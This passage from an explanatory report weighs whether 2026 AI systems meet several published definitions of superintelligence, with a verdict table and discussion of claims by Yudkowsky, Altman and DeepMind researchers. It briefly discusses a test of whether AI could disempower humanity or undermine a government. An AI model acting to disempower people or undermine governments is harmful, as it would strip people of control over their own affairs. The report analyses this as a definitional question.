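| Morris and colleagues' Level 5 | Not met | Models still do worse than ordinary professionals at much of their work |
| Genewein and colleagues | Not met | AI that cannot replace one employee cannot outperform tens of thousands of experts in virtually every domain |
| Imas and colleagues, general version | Not met | Some people are still better at some tasks |
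| Imas and colleagues, version in the example | Not met | Doubling the number of agents achieves less than doubling one agent's work, so coordination is below 1 |
| Sanders and Casar's ability test, summary | Met, if "humans" means average adults | AI matches them in mathematics, reading, writing, coding and many other domains |
| Sanders and Casar's ability test, introduced bill | Undecidable | "Most domains or tasks" has no list, and "human" has no level |
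| Sanders and Casar's disempowerment test | Undecidable | Outsiders cannot test the strongest models, and "undermining" a government has no clear meaning |

Whether a system reaches Level 5 depends most on which tasks are on the list, because it has to win at only "most" of them. If the list included only tasks whose answers a computer can check, the best AI of December 2026 might pass or come close. It would clearly fail if the list gave more weight to managing people, judging arguments and carrying a project through several months.

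Genewein and colleagues' definition is easier to apply, even though nobody can assemble the group it describes. The group can give a task to its best member, so any task at which one person beats the AI counts against the AI. The uncertainty about what 30,000 experts could do matters only once AI outperforms individuals at nearly every task.

The result for Imas and colleagues' example depends on Ord's measurement of how much agents gain from working in groups. The experiment used particular models and tasks, and the Fermat project shows that better software can improve coordination considerably. But no result so far suggests a coordination value above 1.

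The ability test in Sanders and Casar's summary is the only one that today's AI passes on a natural reading. It is also the least demanding, because it does not require AI to outperform people.

The disempowerment test is harder to judge. The announcement about cryptography makes it somewhat more plausible that an unreleased model could do serious damage, but disempowering humanity would also require carrying out plans over months or years, and current models seem weakest at that. It is reasonable to guess that no system meets the full test. A court could rule either way on the weaker wording about "undermining" the US government.

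### Claims that superintelligence is here or near

Williams reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Yudkowsky compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nuclear weapons usually need about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is already done at 15%, so the comparison implies that superintelligence is close but has not arrived.

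Yudkowsky's definition requires a system to exceed every human at almost every mental task, so one proof cannot meet it. In his warning, he assumes that the other abilities will soon follow. Williams also describes the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed for such a proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, in which case AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

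The forecasting results are evidence against the strongest version of that view. Political and economic questions are much messier than mathematics, yet within about a year bots went from trailing the professionals by 20 points to nearly tying them. The results from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind support a weaker version, in which progress spreads beyond mathematics but more slowly.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was probably a poor choice of warning sign for superintelligence. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. AI systems that fail every demanding definition in the table have now proved it with guidance from a good mathematician.

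Sceptics have to explain why so many well-informed people expected slower progress. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a set that includes the Riemann hypothesis. These errors were about mathematics, but they are a reason not to be too confident about when AI will learn to do an ordinary job.

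Laboratory heads mostly describe superintelligence as approaching. Sam Altman has suggested that AGI may already have "whooshed by", but his own candidate definition of superintelligence requires an AI that can run a country or a major company better than any person, and no AI has shown that it can. In November, he and Greg Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that would be pointless if they thought it was many decades away.

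Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from AI. A month later, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true if each improvement takes more work than the last, so that AI's help keeps progress steady instead of accelerating it.

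Researchers at the same company have published two of the clearest statements that superintelligence has not arrived. Genewein and colleagues write that current models are superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" even for AGI, which they set at the level of the median human. Imas and colleagues find that models match or exceed people in many domains but are "still fairly poor at coordinating". Both groups' standards for superintelligence are among the highest in the table, but the objection that models are not general enough would also apply to much lower standards.

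People who say superintelligence already exists tend to mean something else by the word. Glen Weyl applies it to corporations, religions and democracies, and the White House now applies it to AI in general. Neither usage depends on what AI achieved in 2026.
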